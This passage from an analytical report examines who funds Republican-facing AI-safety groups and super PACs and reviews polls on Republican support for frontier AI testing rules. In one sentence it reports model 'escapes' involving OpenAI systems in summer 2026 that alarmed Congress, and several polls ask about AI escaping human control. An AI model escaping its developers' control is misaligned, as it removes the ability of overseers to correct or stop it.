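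Some of the sharpest criticism of this secrecy came from people who follow the safety movement closely. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies had moved at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors into super PACs. The group's rival, Leading the Future, names all donors to its super PACs, though it also funds a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, and Cohen said the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

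Much less is on record about who funds Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI. According to the *Alliance for Secure AI* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the group opposed both the moratorium and Trump's order against state AI laws, and in March 2026 it launched a website that counts jobs lost to AI. These activities don't show whether its donors are Democrats.

### Did the donors manufacture distrust of AI?

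According to Fortune, Sacks had made a broader claim in November 2025, that public distrust of AI wasn't organic. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research on hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that by September 2026 senior figures in the Trump administration were also blaming effective altruism.

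Weiss-Blatt's research shows that donors paid people to warn about AI. To show that the warnings caused the public's distrust, Sacks would also need evidence that the public had adopted the fears the donors paid to spread. The available evidence suggests it had not. The Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among their possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships, although Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

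A New Jersey protest in July 2026 shows the problem with Sacks's theory. Humans First had called a national day of protest against data centers, and residents already fighting one in their county joined. Transformer's reporter found that they knew little about the group beyond its name. One organizer learned about Kremer's past from a journalist that day.

The AI industry also spends money to shape public opinion. Pixel Envy cites a Wired report that marketers working on behalf of Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to spread warnings about Chinese AI. Some Americans' fear of China is still real, even if groups pay to promote it.

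### Kremer and Allen

The donors' motives matter less than whether their money changed what Republicans said or did. Kremer's case supports the accusation. She had spent her career on the Tea Party, Trump's campaigns and the dispute over the 2020 election. She met Allen in December 2025, and within weeks Steinhauser recommended her for a job the Center for AI Safety had created. She told Transformer she had learned what effective altruism was only a couple of months before. Her known work on AI began when she was recruited, and the recruiters chose her because she could reach conservatives.

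Kremer's next moves fit the accusation less well. She has turned Humans First toward fighting data centers, which Anthropic needs as much as OpenAI does. She has also lost standing with potential allies. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead Build American AI, compared her to the French officer who led the storming of the Bastille. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, attacked her group's "populist packaging". Trump had invited her to the Oval Office in 2019, but according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source familiar with the administration said that nobody in Humans First had any "access, visibility, or influence" in the White House.

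Allen's history is stronger evidence against the accusation. He was already attacking transhumanism on Bannon's show when he met the center's leaders, and by May 2025 he was summarizing his beliefs as "Humans First", which later became the name of the center's project. He also disagrees with the people who helped him start the project. He was never convinced that AI will destroy humanity, and he thinks some of the warnings are exaggerated, though useful for building a movement.

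Allen then left because he objected to the split into left and right. If the center had wanted him only as a conservative face, the new, all-conservative Humans First would have been the ideal place for him. He told NBC that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged", and his departure makes that easier to believe. But Allen wants to belong to neither party, so his independence is better evidence about the populist right than about Republican politicians.

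Stewart's record is mixed. In October 2025, a month before he and Carson launched Public First, he was chairing the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, according to its *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025). His interest therefore predates the safety donors' money, and he developed part of it inside Trump's camp. But his stated positions on testing and China are close to Anthropic's, and he gained a super PAC and doesn't seem to have lost anything by holding them.

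Mark Beall also held his view before he ran a safety super PAC or lobbied for the AI Policy Network. In January 2024, he told VentureBeat that the country had to manage catastrophic risks from AI. His consultancy was then preparing its report for the State Department, so he already had a professional interest in the subject, though that interest didn't depend on Democratic campaign donors.

The order of events is clearer for officeholders. Hawley introduced his testing bill in September 2025, two months before Public First existed and ten months before its advertisements praised him. Donors may have helped him keep going, but their money can't be why he took the position.

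### Money from the same people, for different views

Coefficient Giving has also supported people who oppose much of the safety agenda. It gave two grants totaling $976,000 to the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, according to *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an investigation by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. The foundation published Dean Ball's argument for a minimal state, and Ball has argued against licensing and a ban on superintelligence. A grant from Moskovitz's circle is therefore a poor predictor of what a conservative will recommend.

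The source of a warning also doesn't determine whether it is accurate. The escapes that alarmed Congress in the summer of 2026 involved models from OpenAI, whose president helps fund the rival network. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the escapes, and a Republican can take those disclosures seriously without trusting any safety donor.

The AI industry also funds politicians in both parties. Leading the Future moved $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican affiliates in the second quarter of 2026, Axios reported. By October it had backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans, and it told Curi that any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate. If funding people in both parties were proof that the Republicans are a cover, the same would be true of the Democrats Leading the Future backs.

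This comparison shows that the method is ordinary, but it doesn't clear Public First, because both networks could be buying the appearance of wider support than they have. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a small group of companies and investors spending heavily to shape the rules for their own products. A Republican who takes help from either network is accepting money from people with a commercial interest in the result.

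Public First's spending on Republicans doesn't look token, though. Outside the Bores race, its super PACs spent about $6.5 million supporting Republicans and $2.4 million supporting Democrats, by Citation Needed's count.

### What the missing names could change

Anonymous donors gave most of Public First Action's money, so Bull Moose's accusation depends partly on who they are. Bull Moose would be right that Democrats finance the main group promoting Republicans on AI safety if a few Democratic megadonors supplied the bulk of that $60 million, but wrong on that point if it came from Republicans or people with no partisan history. Learning who the donors are would not change when Allen and Hawley took up AI safety, but it could change how a Republican voter sees Stewart's commercials.

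Further election filings probably won't settle this, because a super PAC can stop at Public First Action's name.

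## What do Republican voters want?

Most Republican voters say they want the government to regulate AI. When pollsters describe a specific rule to address frontier AI risks, usually about two-thirds or more of Republican voters support it. But the polls that ask most directly about such rules come from groups that campaign for them, and few Republicans seem to consider the subject urgent.

### Testing required by law

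In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters for ARI, which wants mandatory testing of frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked, "Which approach would you prefer for oversight of advanced AI systems?" Respondents could choose one of three answers:

- "Independent security testing should be required by law for the most advanced AI systems" (71 percent).
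- "AI companies should voluntarily test their own systems for risks" (17 percent).
- Companies should release AI systems "without any mandatory or voluntary safety or security testing standards" (12 percent).

The margin of error was 4 points, so sampling error can't explain a lead that large. The questionnaire may explain some of it. This question had no "not sure" option, though most of the others did. It was also fifth on the list, and the first four mentioned terrorists and hostile governments, described a plan Trump was considering to test models before release, cited his support for safeguards, and quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promising to keep things safe. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already learned that their president leaned toward testing.

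Another question offered two kinds of compulsory federal review, one modeled on drug approval, and "neither", the only answer open to Republicans who preferred voluntary testing. Only 9 percent chose "neither". In a third question, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a model's release if national security experts had determined that it posed a serious cyber or biological threat. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar power, but respondents had to assume that experts had already found the model dangerous, which is what officials and companies would fight over.

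### Are the parties really this close?

A month later, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared Republican and Democratic voters. The institute, which also favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 through online panels that people choose to join. It asked whether they preferred mandatory safety and security standards for the most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, or an approach that held users responsible for any illegal activity. The standards won support from 77 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats. In each party, 72 percent supported mandatory safety testing before release.

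The institute called the partisan differences "negligible", but its sample is too small to show that. A subgroup's margin of error is roughly the full sample's margin divided by the square root of the subgroup's share. The institute's full sample had a margin of 4.2 points, so a party that made up 40 percent of it would have a margin of about 6.6 points. Subgroup margins published by the polling company Ipsos (2026) fit this rule, with 2.9 points for all 1,215 adults and 5.6 points for the 324 Republicans among them.

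Republicans were about 34 percent of the institute's sample, which raises the margin of error for Republicans to about 7.2 points. The margin for a gap between two groups of that size is around 8 to 10 points, so the five-point gap on mandatory standards could be zero or 13 points among all voters. These margins cover only random error, and people who sign up for online surveys may differ from other voters in ways that statistical adjustment can't correct.

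The survey also seems to contain a wider partisan gap than the report states. The report says 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans supported a formal review before release, and that the widest partisan gap on any question was 11 points. But the Star-Telegram reported from the same survey that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a "formal review process", a gap of 12 points. The two sets of figures probably come from different questions. In one, respondents said whether they supported such a review, and in the other they chose between a review and a "light touch". The newspaper's figures for Democrats, Republicans and independents average about 68 percent, which matches the total for the second question. If the newspaper used the second question, Republicans gave nearly the same answer both times, and the light-touch alternative mostly raised support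 for a review among Democrats.

In another pair of questions, support for a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative. When the institute offered voters no regulation as the alternative, 63 percent chose the ban. When it offered mandatory standards, only 21 percent did. An advocate could cite the first result as a mandate for stopping AI development, while an opponent could cite the second to claim that hardly anyone wants to.

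### Independent polls

Pollsters with no position on frontier-risk rules have mostly asked about AI in general. A respondent who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of deepfakes or children's chatbots, so these polls are better evidence of Republicans' attitudes toward AI regulation than of their support for any particular bill.

Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall reported the answers in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* and noted that Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that a Fox News poll, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm, asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting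 the public interest over promoting innovation.

Other polls asked people to judge the present situation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll on the speed of AI development by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reported results by party from a Reuters/Ipsos poll on stricter regulation. Navigator Research, which published *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), advises progressives on messaging, so its poll is less neutral than the rest.

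| Poll | Date and sample | Answer | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | U.S. adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 79% | 88% |
| Balara, for Fox News | May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put the public interest ahead of innovation | 77% | 83% |
| Navigator Research | October 2026 | More regulation | 61% | 74% |
| 商傳媒, on Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026, registered voters | Stricter regulation | 61% | 80% |
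| Labow, for AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 54% | 76% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Government has done too little | 53% | 77% |

A majority of Republicans gave the cautious answer to all six questions, but the size of the majority varied. On the two questions that weighed safety or the public interest against speed or innovation, more than three-quarters of Republicans chose caution, and the parties were 6 to 9 points apart. On the other four, which asked whether AI was moving too fast or the country needed more rules, 53 to 61 percent of Republicans chose caution, and the parties were 13 to 24 points apart. Those gaps are too large for sampling error to explain.

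One likely reason is that in 2026, calling the existing rules too weak meant criticizing a Republican administration. A Vanderbilt University poll from March fits this explanation. Its question about regulating AI made no comparison to what the government was already doing, and 61 percent of Republicans favored regulation, as did 56 percent of Democrats (Axios, *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*, 2026).

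The AP-NORC poll came closest to the concern about frontier AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar answers across parties. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, and the question didn't specify a rule that would keep AI under human control.

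Trump's supporters find it harder to choose AI regulation when it could mean falling behind China. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) asked people who had voted for him in 2024 whether they would rather have safe, well-regulated AI even if China developed the technology faster, or beat China even with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with MAGA split evenly, 42 percent to 42 percent. Among his other voters, 54 percent chose safety. Bannon and Kremer present strict AI rules as a MAGA cause, but MAGA voters were less willing than Trump's other voters to put safety ahead of beating China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) asked a similar question in April and found more Republicans for regulation than against it.

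Only 13 percent of Trump voters told POLITICO that the federal government should stay out of AI and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles for companies to work out, but the second answer could describe the voluntary accord that Trump signed in September.

Polls paid for by the AI industry would be a useful check on those from ARI and the AI Policy Institute. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, the blogger danieleth claims that the industry has tried to produce polls with the opposite results and got them only through "truly bonkers polling methodology". He supports regulation and doesn't describe any of those polls, so his claim is weak evidence. Among these sponsors, Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, comes closest to representing the industry. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded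 it to help the United States compete in technology, and its poll has the highest Republican figure in the table.

### Support without urgency

None of these polls shows Republicans ranking an AI catastrophe above jobs, children or prices. When Ipsos asked in August 2026 what the country's most important problem was, Republicans most often chose the economy and jobs (21 percent) and immigration (18 percent). The list of answers did not include AI, and only 5 percent of Republicans chose "other". Some who chose the economy may have been thinking of jobs lost to AI.

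In July, the center-left think tank Third Way asked 1,000 registered voters to rate a long list of worries. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that online predators who target children ranked first, ahead of the rising cost of living, while the pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half. Yet 84 percent of the same voters supported safety standards for the most powerful AI models, including 58 percent who strongly supported them. Strong support for standards on chatbots that children use was higher, at 70 percent. Whittaker gives these figures for all voters. Given AP-NORC's findings, it would be surprising if Republicans worried more than Democrats about the pace of AI.

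This helps explain why Public First's commercials for Republicans were about other things. It also fits the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62 percent worried that it could escape control and endanger humanity. The second figure is high for a fear the president had called a hoax three weeks earlier, but it is still well below the first.

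It is harder to tell whether the issue has decided any votes. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reported that Trump voters in Republican states would oppose Republican candidates who favored speeding up AI. The institute has endorsed mandatory audits, so it has a stake in that finding. People who tell a pollster that one issue would change their vote often vote for their party anyway. The 2026 results can't settle the question because voters were also thinking about the economy and data centers.

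Trump's ratings suggest that Republicans rarely hold the issue against their leaders. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, starting the day after his "hoax" post. Among Republicans, 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation, and more thought Trump prioritized innovation (42 percent) than safety (28 percent). Even so, only 18 percent of Republicans disapproved of his handling of AI policy, while 40 percent approved and the rest weren't sure. A Republican senator who read those numbers would see little risk in either backing a testing bill or ignoring one.

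### Would a party label change the answers?

Some of this support might disappear if voters heard that Democrats had proposed the rule, or grow if they heard that Trump had. Confidence in the government to regulate AI has already shifted with control of the White House. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, under Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, that share had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats.

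Enthusiasm for AI shows a similar pattern. *Support for AI Development* (2024), a project that tracks opinion daily, found that Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Trump's election. It suggested that people may back a powerful new technology more readily when their own party holds power. Demand for regulation may also be dividing by party. In an earlier Navigator Research poll, 59 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats wanted more regulation. By October 2026, the Republican share had risen 2 points and the Democratic share 11.

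These shifts are suggestive, but other things changed over the same months, including the models themselves. An experiment could isolate the effect of a label. Researchers would describe one rule, such as yearly outside audits, to randomly chosen groups of Republicans, tell one group that Hawley supports it and another that Newsom does, and give a third group no name. The existing studies come close to this design without matching it:

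- *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some participants that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had, then asked about AI regulation and a halt to powerful AI. It varied which party misused the technology, not which party proposed the rule.
- The Institute for Family Studies tested statements from Pope Leo XIV, Hawley and Andreessen, and voters agreed more with the first two. Since the speakers also said different things, the test can't separate the name from the message.
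- *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment scheduled to end on November 1, 2026, randomly assigns people to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, before they divide $100 among four organizations. It has not reported results.

The Annenberg survey gives a rough idea of how much naming politicians can widen the partisan gap. The parties were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. When the center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes, a gap of 65 points. That question invited people to pick a side, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a particular rule. Even so, the gap was smaller than on any other issue in the survey.

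### Voters and organizations

Sacks and the Bull Moose Project make accusations against organizations, so surveys of voters can't disprove them. Most Republicans could sincerely agree with what AI safety groups propose even if Democratic donors funded every such group in Washington. Polls also can't show where an opinion came from, so these results don't test Sacks's claim that donors manufactured distrust of AI.

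Polls so far suggest that voters mostly don't regard AI as a Democratic issue. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on handling AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll had Democrats ahead by 13 points. AP-NORC found the parties almost tied, with 39 percent of adults trusting neither.

Schachtel argues that safety groups make a few conservatives' views look common, but far more Republicans than Bannon, Beck and the signers of the Humans First letter choose mandatory testing when a pollster offers it. A member of Congress would still be making the mistake Schachtel describes if they took the 71 percent in ARI's survey as a measure of how much Republicans care.
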